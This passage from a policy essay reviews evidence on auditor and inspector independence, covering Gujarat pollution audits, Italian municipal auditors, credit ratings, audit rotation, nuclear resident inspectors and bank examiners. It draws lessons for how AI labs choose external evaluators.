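Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because the dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an accurate audit. When the regulator's own inspectors found a plant less than 50 percent over a limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10 percent of cases. For plants at more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70 percent.

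Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a parallel trial in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, their 2013 report to 3ie. They roughly doubled government inspections at a random half of a larger group of plants, from two a year to four. The regulator cited these plants for more violations, but in a preliminary analysis their pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers attributed this to the several steps that remain between an inspection and a penalty.

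### Which of the four changes worked

Every plant in the new system got random assignment, pooled payment and back-checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues say the sample was too small to test them separately. They also argue that each part depends on the others. If auditors earn more but nobody checks their work, they can keep the extra money or share it with the client. If a regulator adds back-checks but plants still choose their auditors, auditors can still win business through a reputation for leniency. Random assignment won't help much if the fee is too low to pay for real measurements.

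The bonus for accuracy was the only part of the new system that started later, at the beginning of the second year. During the first year, the pollution auditors reported under the new system drifted down, probably because the plants were getting cleaner. When the bonus began, reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system, where reports stayed flat. The jump suggests that the bonus made auditors more accurate, but the researchers made two other changes at the same time. They showed auditors their first-year scores and drew a new allocation of auditors to plants. Either change could have made the reports stricter without a bonus.

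The risk of a back-check may also improve reporting, even when the client still chooses and pays the auditor. Auditors in the old system did not expect anyone to remeasure their work. When the colleges had recently visited one of an auditor's plants, the auditor's reports on other plants in the old system became more accurate. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

The most informative comparison is among audit firms that worked in both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the researchers had assigned and paid it than when the plant had. This difference would not exist if the new system had worked only by attracting more honest firms. However, a firm may have sent better staff to the plants where back-checks were likely. Duflo and colleagues also compared these firms'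 reports directly with back-checks, which they could do for far fewer readings. In that comparison, the improvement was about three-quarters as large as in the main results and no longer statistically significant.

The result still suggests that a lab could make an evaluator more lenient, as well as choose a lenient one. In the earlier example of five candidates, each had a fixed chance of flagging a problem, and the lab did harm by choosing the most lenient. In Gujarat, firms that could report honestly when a lottery assigned them were more lenient when they needed the client's repeat business. Vetting evaluators for integrity would therefore solve only part of the problem, because an evaluator that passes may still soften its reports if the lab decides whether to rehire it.

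### Italian mayors lose their choice of auditor

A reform in Italy comes closer to isolating the effect of who chooses the auditor. Italian municipalities must have their budgets reviewed by professional auditors, who also advise on tax collection and spending. Until 2012, the mayor effectively chose the auditor for a three-year term, which could be renewed once. During the European debt crisis, the national government, worried about local finances, replaced the mayor's choice with a random draw from a list of qualified accountants. The rules on auditors' pay, which left mayors little discretion, stayed the same.

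Vannutelli's *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (2022) covers 5,603 municipalities between 2007 and 2015. Each switched to the draw when its auditor's term ended. For historical reasons, the terms ended at different times between late 2012 and 2015, so Vannutelli could compare municipalities that had switched with those still waiting.

The draw removed most of the ties between auditors and mayors. Before the reform, 31 percent of auditors lived in the municipality they audited, and 57 percent were serving a second term. Afterwards both figures were about 1 percent or less. The share with the same surname as a local politician fell from 7 percent to 1 percent. The pre-reform figures cover only about 40 percent of municipalities, those where Vannutelli could identify the previous auditor.

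Local finances improved as well. Municipalities with a randomly drawn auditor increased their budget surpluses by 8 percent and their debt repayments by 9 percent without cutting spending. Revenue from the local property tax rose by more than 20 percent, apparently because they got better at finding buildings that owners hadn't declared. The improvement appeared as soon as the new auditor arrived and held steady for the whole three-year term, with no sign that familiarity weakened it.

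The changes were largest where capture had been most likely, for example where a previous auditor had lived locally. They were also larger where the outgoing auditor had been in a first term, and could still be reappointed, than where the auditor had been in a second and final term. In larger municipalities, only accountants who had already worked as municipal auditors could enter the draw. Finances improved there too, which fits the finding from Gujarat that the same auditors behave differently when the client no longer chooses them. In small municipalities, most of the improvement came from places that drew a newcomer, so new people mattered as well.

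The reform also ended reappointment and added nearly 14,000 new auditors to the list, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of random assignment. Italy also had no back-checks. Vannutelli measured whether municipalities did what the national government wanted, which isn't quite the same as whether auditors told the truth. A town's residents might have preferred lower taxes to a bigger surplus.

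Independence may also leave auditors less informed. In a newer summary of the paper, Vannutelli reports larger effects where auditors had more expertise, and suggests a possible trade-off between bias and information, since an auditor new to the town may know less about it. Duflo and colleagues similarly note that financial auditors need time to learn a client's books, and suggest that assignments longer than a year may suit them better.

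A lottery also needs enough people to draw from. Italy has more than 150,000 registered accountants who can work as auditors. About a fifth of the first auditors drawn declined the job, mostly because they lived too far away, but fewer than 3 percent of municipalities needed a second draw. Even Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the experiment. Far fewer organisations can evaluate an advanced AI model, and a lottery among three of them would give a lab a good chance of drawing the one it would have picked anyway.

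### When bond issuers began to pay for their ratings

The history of credit ratings shows the effect of who pays most clearly. A rating agency grades bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. American agencies once sold their ratings to investors, but in the 1970s they began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard and Poor's (S&P) in July 1974. For about four years, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

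Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used this gap as a natural experiment, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While investors still paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose to match Moody's. Bonds becoming safer in general can't explain why the difference disappeared, since that should have raised both agencies' ratings.

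S&P's ratings rose by about 20 percent of one rating category on average. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered the interest rate on a bond by about 0.1 percentage points, which saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. Ratings rose only for bonds that were expected to bring S&P higher fees, or that were riskier and so left the issuer with more at stake. If S&P had adopted a more generous scale for everyone, its ratings of other bonds should have risen too.

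Jiang and colleagues had no equivalent of a back-check, so they can't tell which ratings were right. S&P might have been too harsh before 1974. An issuer that pays can also go to another agency, so S&P's switch to charging issuers gave them some power to choose who rated them.

Actual defaults are a better measure of whether ratings are accurate. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with a longer relationship with a rating agency had better ratings than similar companies but did not default less often. Investors seem to have noticed, because they paid less for these companies' bonds than the ratings would justify. The benefit was larger for companies with more reason to game the rating process, which suggests that it came at least partly from companies learning how to do so, though familiarity could also have biased the ratings.

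Issuers who pay can also shop for a favourable rating, as banks did before the 2008 crisis. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2012), an early version of the Gujarat paper, cites a model by Bolton and colleagues in which competition between rating agencies encourages this shopping. In that model, agencies are especially likely to inflate ratings when issuers pay part of the fee afterwards. In 2008 New York's attorney general and the agencies agreed that issuers would have to pay upfront. An agency paid upfront can disappoint the issuer without losing the current fee, but it still risks losing the next job.

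The early version also shows how badly ratings could fail. S&P had given AAA, its top grade, to many collateralised debt obligations, which are securities made by bundling debts such as mortgages. By mid-2009, 80 percent of those rated AAA between 2005 and 2007 had fallen below investment grade. Much of that was due to a housing crash that few people expected, so the figure does not measure the effect of issuer payment. A study by Griffin and Tang, which Duflo and colleagues also cite, is more telling. It found that an internal surveillance team at one agency judged these securities more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side.

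Ratings would not become neutral if investors paid for them. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises research in which participants' ratings favoured the paying investor's position, although less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors. An investor who already owns a bond, for instance, would want its rating to stay high. The same concern applies to proposals for a pooled fund to pay AI evaluators, because whoever controls the fund could have preferences too.

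### What the regulators kept

Gujarat adopted part of the reform. 3ie reports that the pollution board approved random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks in 2012, but it needed the High Court's permission, and the changes took effect only in January 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither officials nor audit firms can influence who audits whom. Plants still pay for their audits, but J-PAL describes the cost as fixed, so they can't bargain over it. The lottery was still in use in April 2020, when a notice postponed that year's draw because of the pandemic, as Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders On Allotment Of Environment* (2020) reports.

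As of 2019, Gujarat had not introduced the back-checks. Officials reviewed the audit reports themselves instead of sending anyone to remeasure. A former official told 3ie that "only a few of the suggestions which were practicable were taken up". 3ie suggests that a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may have prevented the back-checks. The approved plan did not include paying auditors for accuracy. Gujarat therefore runs a combination that the experiment never tested, and without back-checks the board has no good way to tell whether it works. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that even back-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors.

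Officials in other states often praised the Gujarat model but were slower to adopt it. The regulator in the eastern state of Odisha announced in a circular that it would choose auditors at random and pay them itself (OSPCB, 2017). But 3ie found in 2019 that neither Odisha nor Andhra Pradesh, which had also studied the idea, had changed its system. Plants in both states still certified their own compliance.

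Italy partly reversed its random assignment of municipal auditors in December 2019, when large municipalities won back the right to appoint the head of their audit committee during negotiations with the national government over budget measures. By then they had worked with randomly drawn auditors for up to seven years, and they evidently still thought the choice was worth negotiating for.

In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued the Environment Audit Rules, which require auditors to be assigned to projects at random. But the rules leave fees to later guidelines, and their list of auditors' duties includes audits assigned by the "project proponent", the company behind the project. If the guidelines let companies use that clause to pick their auditors and negotiate the fee, they will restore the arrangement that produced the false readings in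 Gujarat. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

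## Rotation of financial and factory auditors

Companies listed on a stock exchange must have an outside firm audit their accounts every year. They choose and pay that firm themselves, as the factories in Gujarat did, and few governments have been willing to take that choice away. Many instead require rotation, which limits how long a company may keep the same auditor.

Limits on how long an auditor can serve a client may apply to a person or to a firm. An audit firm such as Deloitte or KPMG puts one of its partners in charge of each client's audit. Partner rotation replaces that partner with a colleague, while the firm keeps the client, the files and usually most of the team. Firm rotation gives the whole audit to a competing firm. Under partner rotation alone, a company could change its lead audit partner every five years and still keep the same audit firm for a century.

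### The American and European rules

The United States requires only partner rotation. Lead partners could once stay for seven years and return after two. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the energy company Enron went bankrupt and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed. Under the act and later rules, the lead partner and the review partner, who checks the lead partner's work, must leave after five consecutive years and stay away for another five. *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) recounts that large audit firms asked for a shorter absence. Critics objected that a partner could spend a short absence maintaining the client relationship and then return to lead the audit.

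The European Union requires rotation of both audit firms and their lead partners. Since June 2016, listed companies, banks and insurers have had to change their audit firm after ten years. They can extend this to 20 years by putting the audit out to tender, or to 24 if more than one firm conducts the audit, according to FM magazine's *Mandatory audit firm rotation rules published in EU* (2014). Lead partners must change every seven years.

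An auditor that also sells a client other services has more business to lose by upsetting it, so both systems restrict such sales. American auditors, for example, may not keep an audit client's books or design its financial systems. The EU bans many services and caps fees for the rest at 70 percent of the average audit fee over the previous three years. ECMI's *Study on the Audit Directive* counted 234 audited companies above the cap in 2015. More than half had fallen below it by 2018, but another 84 exceeded it that year.

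Members of company audit committees told the researchers that tighter limits on these services had helped auditors' independence and, to a lesser extent, the quality of their work. These are only impressions, from people who help choose the auditor. The limits also reduced competition for some companies' audits, presumably because a firm that earns more from advising a company than it would from auditing it may not want to switch.

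### Finding a problem and reporting it

An auditor must find a problem and then be willing to report it, and time with a client affects these two steps differently. Suppose a new auditor finds 60 percent of serious problems, while an incumbent that knows the business finds 80 percent. Suppose also that both report only 70 percent of what they find because they want the client to reappoint them, while an incumbent in its final term, which cannot be reappointed, reports 90 percent.

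| Auditor | Finds | Reports what it finds | Catches overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer hoping to stay | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.42 |
| Incumbent hoping to stay | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Incumbent in its final term | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |

With these numbers, replacing an incumbent with a newcomer makes the audit worse at first. Rotation would improve the audit immediately only if familiarity had made the incumbent so lenient that it reported less than about 53 percent of what it found.

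The gain in the final term depends on the auditor's effort. An auditor who is leaving may put in less effort. If it finds less than about 62 percent of problems, it catches fewer than when it hoped to stay. But it also knows that a competitor will soon review the same accounts. The American audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), considered requiring firm rotation in 2011, though the United States never adopted it. Its discussion paper included the argument that Andersen would have treated Enron very differently if it had known that a rival would take over the next year.

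Theory alone does not settle how auditors behave near the end of their term. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, 2013) cites one model in which auditors plan their worst work for the last period and another in which they become stricter as the end approaches.

### A new partner from the same firm

Gipper, Hail and Leuz used confidential data that the PCAOB collects for its inspections. The data cover 3,333 clients of six large American audit firms from 2008 to 2014, and 3,852 changes of lead partner, 62 percent of which happened because of the five-year limit. They looked for signs of a poor audit, including accounts the company later had to correct, faults that inspectors found, and unusually large accruals, which are the parts of reported profit that don't correspond to cash received or paid.

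On average, audits got no worse over a partner's five years, and new partners brought little benefit from a fresh look. The test could detect a change in accruals as small as 0.07 percent of a company's assets per year. Audits also had room to improve, since PCAOB inspectors found deficiencies in 34 percent of those they examined, although the regulator selects these audits and they may not be typical. However, companies announced corrections to earlier accounts more often in the two years after a rotation, perhaps because new partners noticed mistakes their predecessors had missed. The published version, *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, reaches the same overall conclusion.

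This could mean that familiarity does little harm to American audits, because investors, regulators and the threat of lawsuits also keep auditors careful. Or the rule could be working, because five years is too short for familiarity to do harm. It's impossible to tell from the data which explanation is right, because nobody in the sample was allowed to stay for ten years.

Rotation did cost audit firms money, because they worked more hours for lower fees in a new partner's first year. Both trends reversed over the following years. The drop in fees was clear only in cities where audit firms competed strongly, which suggests that clients used the change of partner to bargain. At larger clients, the next partner seems to have started shadowing the outgoing one before the handover. This preserves knowledge of the client, but it may also pass on the old partner's assumptions.

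Many partners also left before the limit. When a partner left without an ordinary reason such as retirement or promotion, the client's accounts for the previous year were more likely to need correcting, and inspectors were more likely to have found faults. Audit firms therefore seem to remove some partners whose work is poor, even when no rule requires it.

Research on China has found a clearer benefit. *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) used records of audit adjustments, which are corrections that auditors require before a company publishes its accounts. Adjustments measure an auditor's work more directly than the published accounts, which also reflect the company's own care and honesty. They were more frequent in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The increase before the handover suggests that partners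 work more carefully when they expect a colleague to review their work.

*Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality* (Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu, 2014) also found better audits in the three years after a rotation, in a sample of 273 Chinese companies. The improvement was greatest in provinces with weak legal institutions and less concentrated audit markets, with none found where legal institutions were more developed. That may be why the American results show so little improvement. In China, rotation may also achieve less than it could, because incoming and outgoing partners often have close connections, as CUHK Business School points out.

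### A new firm

A competitor has no reason to defend the previous firm's work, so changing firms should have a larger effect than changing partners. In the American data, 431 companies switched audit firms. In the first year, the new firm was more likely to report serious weaknesses in the company's financial controls, but the PCAOB was also more likely to find fault with the new firm's audit. The new firms may have been more willing to criticise and more likely to make mistakes. But these companies chose to switch, and some may have done so because they were already in trouble.

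Italy offers better evidence because it forced companies to switch audit firms. A 1975 law introduced firm rotation, which covered all listed companies by the mid-1980s. Until a reform in 2006, an audit firm served a three-year term that the client could renew twice. Most companies kept the same firm for the full nine years.

*Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) found that incoming audit firms worked 17 percent more hours than normal in their first year but charged 16 percent less, or roughly 28 percent less per hour. They later more than recovered the discount through higher fees. Departing firms charged 7 percent extra in their final year, though there was no sign that they reduced their effort. Companies therefore paid more overall. Audits were also worse at first, with lower-quality reported earnings in the first three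 years after a change than in later years.

Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta compared auditors' three terms at 171 Italian companies between 1985 and 2004. They measured how far each company's working capital, such as stock and unpaid customer bills, exceeded the level expected from its sales, because overstating these items makes profit look better. The excess was lower in the third term than in the first, by 1.2 percent of sales. Simple averages for the first two terms did not differ significantly. If auditors had improved only by learning about the client, some of the improvement should have appeared in the second term. The timing suggests they became stricter once they had no reappointment to lose. However, more cautious accounts are not necessarily more accurate, and the study had no independent measure of the companies' true finances.

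Inexperience with a client also seems to have made audits worse. Italy's stock market regulator suspended audit partners whom it suspected of not applying auditing standards properly. Auditors in their first three years with a client received 58 percent of these suspensions, although only 39 percent of the observations in Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta's sample came from those years.

An audit does not always improve when the auditor knows the engagement will soon end. Italian audit firms must now leave a client after nine years and partners after seven, so a partner who takes over in the firm's eighth year has only two years with the client. Mazza and colleagues found lower-quality audits where partners had a short time left, according to EUTRUST's *When Auditor Rotation Creates a Short Horizon*. Such a partner has little reason to spend months learning a business they will soon leave.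 A firm in its third term has already learned the business, so the two findings are compatible.

The newer EU rule has a shorter record. *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations* (Federsel, 2024) examined key audit matters, the part of an audit report that describes the areas needing most attention. It found that new audit firms took a fresh view of these areas but new partners had less influence, perhaps because audit firms standardise their reports and phase partners in gradually. A change in the report shows that the new firm saw the company differently, but not that it caught more errors.

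The EU also hoped rotation would help smaller audit firms compete. *Auditor Concentration after a Regulatory Experiment* (2026) compares the companies covered by the rule with unlisted companies, with the United States and with Italy, and estimates that market concentration fell little or not at all. *A decade of EU audit reform* (Thomadakis, 2025) reports that the number of auditors and audit firms has declined significantly and that the market remains concentrated. A large company that must change auditors may therefore have only two or three realistic candidates, and may already know which is easiest to work with.

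### Auditors who return to the same factory

Brands that sell clothes, toys and electronics often hire auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan that auditors had certified weeks earlier. Locked emergency exits trapped some of the workers. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, which one large auditing company conducted between 2004 and 2009.

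The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. If the team included someone who had audited the factory before, the expected number fell about 4 percent, to 6.2. If the factory or its agent, rather than the brand, paid for the audit, it fell 8 percent, to 5.9.

A returning auditor might find fewer violations because the factory has fixed some. Short and colleagues allowed for this by comparing each factory with itself over time and adjusting for its number of previous audits. The factories also had little chance to pick lenient auditors, because the auditing company assigned staff mainly by language and availability. The 4 percent difference is therefore fairly good evidence that auditors report fewer violations when they are familiar with a factory.

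The auditors may have overlooked new problems because they concentrated on the ones they remembered, rather than because they had grown fond of the managers. It is also possible that the newcomers were too strict, since nobody reinspected the factories.

General experience had the opposite effect from familiarity with one factory. Teams with more years at the auditing company recorded more violations, although each further year added less. Each extra training course taken by the team's best-trained member was associated with 0.14 more violations, so two courses would roughly offset the effect of a returning auditor. An auditing company can rotate staff between factories and keep their general skills, which makes this cheaper than changing firms. Short and colleagues recommend such rotation, but few of the managers they interviewed worried about sending the same auditors back to a factory,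 and several said doing so made audits quicker.

### When the client chooses the replacement

A term limit removes the hope of reappointment, and the Italian evidence suggests that this changes how auditors behave. Under the old Italian rules, an audit firm could serve three three-year terms, so the limit helped only in the last one. During the first two, the firm still had a reason to please the client, and the replacement the client later chose would face the same pressure. The 2006 reform replaced the three terms with a single nine-year appointment, which should remove this pressure from the start. But an audit firm also wants other clients, and a reputation for leniency may help it win them.

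Rotation also brings in someone who did not approve last year's accounts. In China, the prospect of a new auditor seems to have improved audits even before the handover. But a new firm chosen by the client knows little about the business at first. It also strongly wants to keep the work, as the first-year discounts in Italy suggest.

South Korea's financial regulator can make a company that seems likely to manipulate its accounts switch to an auditor the regulator chooses. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta report that Kim and Yi (2009) found less manipulation of earnings after such changes. The companies may have behaved better partly because they knew the regulator was watching, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of who chose the auditor.

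A time limit may achieve little on its own. Under Gujarat's old system for auditing factories, audit firms had to leave a plant after three years, but the plant chose the replacement, and false reports remained common.

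## Inspectors stationed in banks and nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, and US bank regulators assign full-time teams of examiners to the largest banks, often with desks in the bank's offices. A public agency pays these inspectors and decides where they work, so unlike the Gujarat auditors, they don't depend on clients for repeat business. But while most auditors only visit a client, they may spend years among the people they inspect.

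Charnock and colleagues cite nuclear inspectors and bank examiners as precedents for embedded assessments at AI labs. American rules require a nuclear plant to give inspectors an office and the same access as its regular employees, and forbid plant staff to warn each other that an inspector has arrived. Bank examiners can look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Plants and banks can't refuse any of this, whereas the evaluators now working inside AI labs are there because the labs agreed.

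### How long a nuclear inspector may stay

Before 1978, NRC inspectors travelled to plants from regional offices. They spent only about a quarter of their time on site, much of it reading records instead of watching work, according to GAO's *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation*, a 1983 report by the audit agency of the US Congress. Resident inspectors could see far more. Congress worried, however, that daily contact with plant staff would cost them their objectivity, and the NRC responded with a limit on how long they could stay at one plant. It has changed the limit five times since:

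| Year | Longest stay at one plant | Main reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| By 1980 | 3 years | Objectivity |
| 1981 | 5 years | Trouble recruiting and keeping inspectors |
| 1984 | No fixed limit | Fear of losing experienced inspectors |
| 1988 | 5 years | Objectivity and a fresh look at the plant |
| 1998 | 7 years | Budget |
| 2025 | 10 years | Trouble filling posts |

Callan (1997), in *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity*, recounts the changes up to 1988. The commission had asked for a paper weighing inspectors' objectivity against their expertise, but Callan gives figures only for experience and turnover. The statement that the five-year limit "appears to have contributed" to objectivity is Callan's judgment.

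The later extensions had even less to do with objectivity. Suspending the five-year rule for two years would save $1.75 million, and the NRC described the suspension as a possible pilot for longer stays. *Staff Requirements* (Hoyle, 1998) then made seven years the standard limit, citing "the realities of the budget situation". When the NRC moved to ten years, *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) told staff to assess the effects on recruitment and retention but didn't mention objectivity. *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* (Hanson, 2025) supported the change for the same staffing reasons. In June 2026 the NRC extended the ten-year limit to inspectors at nuclear fuel facilities, this time adding guidance on objectivity (NRC, *Inspection Manual Change Notice 26-028*, 2026).

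The limits on how long nuclear inspectors can stay at one plant are therefore based on judgment. The NRC does not seem to have compared inspectors' findings in their second year at a plant with those in their eighth.

The evidence against rotating inspectors is not much better than the evidence for it. In 1983 GAO opposed mandatory rotation, partly because the NRC had not found lost objectivity to be a significant problem, but GAO conceded that the NRC's ways of testing for it were limited. Canada's regulator told GAO that it had kept two inspectors at each plant for about 20 years without requiring them to move, and knew of no case of lost objectivity. That is weak evidence, because an inspector who has become lenient writes fewer findings, which gives managers less to notice.

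GAO had better evidence that moving inspectors reduces their expertise. Resident inspectors said they needed one to two years to learn a plant, which is 20 to 40 percent of a full stay under a five-year limit and 10 to 20 percent under a ten-year limit. Some also said that after a couple of years they began to see patterns in faults that had looked isolated, which led them to deeper problems.

Many inspectors leave long before any limit applies. In November 1997, when the limit was five years, the average resident had been at their current plant for 1.4 years and the average senior resident for 2.1. These stays were still under way, so their final lengths were longer. But 22 percent of inspectors left the programme that year, twice the rate of three years earlier. At that time, inexperience was probably a bigger problem at most plants than excessive familiarity.

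### Checking whether an inspector is still objective

According to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program* (2022), inspectors usually live near the plant, but the agency discourages them from joining social activities with plant employees. They must also disclose any earlier relationship with plant staff or contractors.

The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, updated in 2025, defines objectivity as freedom from "both partiality and antagonism" toward a plant. Every resident inspector must spend at least a week a year inspecting somewhere else. Managers must try to watch each inspector at work once a year and assess the inspector's objectivity in the annual performance review. They consider, for example, whether the inspector independently verifies what the plant reports. Residents can stay at one plant for only a limited number of years, but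 this limit doesn't restrict the total time they can work as residents.

An inspector can spend a week at another plant with little disruption and without losing their knowledge of their own. One resident inspector told GAO that judging whether a plant is clean enough is partly subjective and that seeing other plants gives inspectors a basis for comparison. But the NRC monitors its compliance with these procedures more closely than their effectiveness. In 2025, its metric for "Resident Inspector Objectivity through Diverse Experience" got the worst rating, red. Aird (2026) attributes this to a government shutdown and expects the rating to recover, in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025*. The metric's name suggests that it measures inspectors' exposure to other sites, so even a green rating would not show that inspectors report what they find.

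Managers also ask plant executives how the inspectors are doing. This can expose an inspector who is rude or mistaken, but it also gives the plant a way to complain about a strict one. The NRC tells managers to check whether negative comments are valid before acting on them.

Specialists from the regional offices could provide a better test. They inspect the same plants as the residents, so the NRC could compare their findings and see whether the gap grows with the resident's years on site. That would work like the back-checks in Gujarat. But the NRC is now making some regional inspections smaller and less frequent and giving residents part of the work, which will leave fewer outside findings to compare.

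### Two supervisors for the same bank

Bank supervision has produced stronger evidence because, under American law, different agencies examine the same bank in turn. States charter and examine many banks, which a federal agency also examines. Since the mid-1990s, state and federal examiners have alternated at many of these banks on a fixed cycle of 12 or 18 months. The federal examiner comes from the Federal Reserve if the bank is a member of the Federal Reserve System, and otherwise from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC).

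Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) used this rotation in *Inconsistent Regulators* to compare how strict the agencies were. Their main sample covered state banks with under $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*. Both agencies apply the same rules and end each examination by rating the bank from 1 (best) to 5. The rating is called CAMELS, after its six components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk.

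A risky bank may seek out a lenient supervisor by changing its charter, so a simple comparison of banks under lenient and strict supervisors would be misleading. JPMorgan Chase's main bank, for example, switched from a national to a state charter and back during the study period, although the paper doesn't say that it was looking for leniency. The fixed cycle removes this choice. If a bank is in decline, whichever agency arrives second will see it in worse shape, but across thousands of banks the state arrives second about as often as the federal agency. Both therefore see banks in the same average condition, and any consistent difference in ratings comes from the agencies themselves.

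Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners also upgraded banks more often, partly undoing the federal downgrades. The gap was largest for the management component of the rating, where examiners have the most discretion. Banks seemed to tidy up their accounts slightly before federal examinations, so the true difference in strictness may be larger.

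Under federal supervision, banks reported more bad loans and held more capital. States whose examiners were more lenient than the federal ones had more bank failures, and more of their banks failed to repay the government aid they received in the 2008 crisis. A large gap between the federal and state ratings of a bank also predicted later severe distress at that bank. These findings make it unlikely that federal examiners were simply too harsh, although a weak local economy could cause both lenient ratings and bank failures. The 2014 version of *Inconsistent Regulators* makes a slightly weaker claim than the 2013 version, stating in its abstract that inconsistency "may" make regulation less effective.

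State examiners were most lenient where unemployment was high, which suggests that they were protecting the local economy. They were also more lenient where they lacked money and skilled staff. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for corruption, including the hope of a job at a bank, as an explanation. An agency can be lenient because of the people it answers to, even if none of its examiners has friends at a bank or hopes to work at one.

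Alternating between agencies also differs from replacing one agency's staff. Before the rotation began, both agencies examined a bank in every period. Agarwal and colleagues found that supervision became more lenient once they took turns, because the stricter agency no longer took part in every examination. The study doesn't show what happens when an examiner stays in one bank for years, because it compares agencies rather than individual examiners' careers.

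### Deference at the New York Fed

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises many of the largest banks on Wall Street. After the 2008 crisis, its president, William Dudley, wanted to know why its examiners had failed to stop the banks from taking so much risk. David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, recalled in Senate testimony that Dudley called him in the late spring of 2009 (Beim, 2014). Dudley gave him unlimited access on the condition that he keep the results secret (PropertyCasualty360, *Inside the New York Fed*, 2014).

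Beim interviewed dozens of employees, many of whom thought supervisors showed "excessive deference to banks", according to a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *Inside New York Fed* (2014). Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump* reports that examiners who worked inside banks relied on good relationships to get information and often believed that avoiding confrontation helped. One supervisor described the experience as regulatory capture. New York Fed officials asked Beim to remove that phrase, according to ICBA's *Regulatory Capture Old News for Community Banks* (2014). ICBA is a trade group for small banks and had its own reasons to object to lenient treatment of large ones.

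Much of the trouble Beim described was inside the New York Fed itself. Examiners feared contradicting their bosses, and managers weakened findings by insisting on consensus. CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014) reports that examiners also told Beim it was demoralising when a bank complained about them and senior managers did not back them. Moving these examiners out of the banks would not fix this. Beim relied on interviews conducted after a disaster and had no comparison group of examiners based elsewhere, so the evidence can't show how much of the deference came from working inside banks.

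Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed in late 2011 as an examiner at Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman lacked an adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. By her account, her superiors pressed her to change this finding and dismissed her in May 2012 because she refused. She sued in 2013. In 2014, journalists published excerpts from about 46 hours of conversations she had secretly recorded at work, and the recordings made Beim's report widely known.

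The New York Fed rejected her allegations and said it had fired her only because of her performance. A court threw out her suit because it found that federal whistleblower law did not protect her complaint, and it did not decide whether she was right about Goldman. The recordings show managers urging an examiner to soften a finding, but it is harder to tell whether they were protecting the bank or correcting what they saw as an overstatement.

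The Federal Reserve has since made it easier for examiners to disagree. In 2016 its inspector general found that none of the four regional Reserve Banks supervising the largest firms had a formal way for examiners to report a dissenting view. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision*, from 2017, reports that examination teams by then had to include a slide on disagreements in their annual assessment presentations. Two New York examiners called this helpful, though a committee above them still made the final decision on the rating.

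Recent changes could again give banks more influence over their examiners. In 2026 the Federal Reserve told banks to report to senior staff any examiners who don't follow its new supervision standards, according to Price (2026). It also told its staff to stop most reviews that compare how several large banks handle the same issue, which banks had called fishing expeditions. These reviews let a regulator re-examine practices that the examiners assigned to a bank may have come to accept as normal.

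### Rotating examiners and moving them out

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, require the officials in charge of supervising a large bank to rotate every five years. The FDIC also rotates its lead examiners, and at small banks they may not conduct more than two examinations in a row. But it sets no limit for its case managers at large banks, who have important decision-making authority even though they are not always on site. GAO first recommended such a limit after several banks failed in 2023, and American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* reports that GAO repeated the recommendation in 2026.

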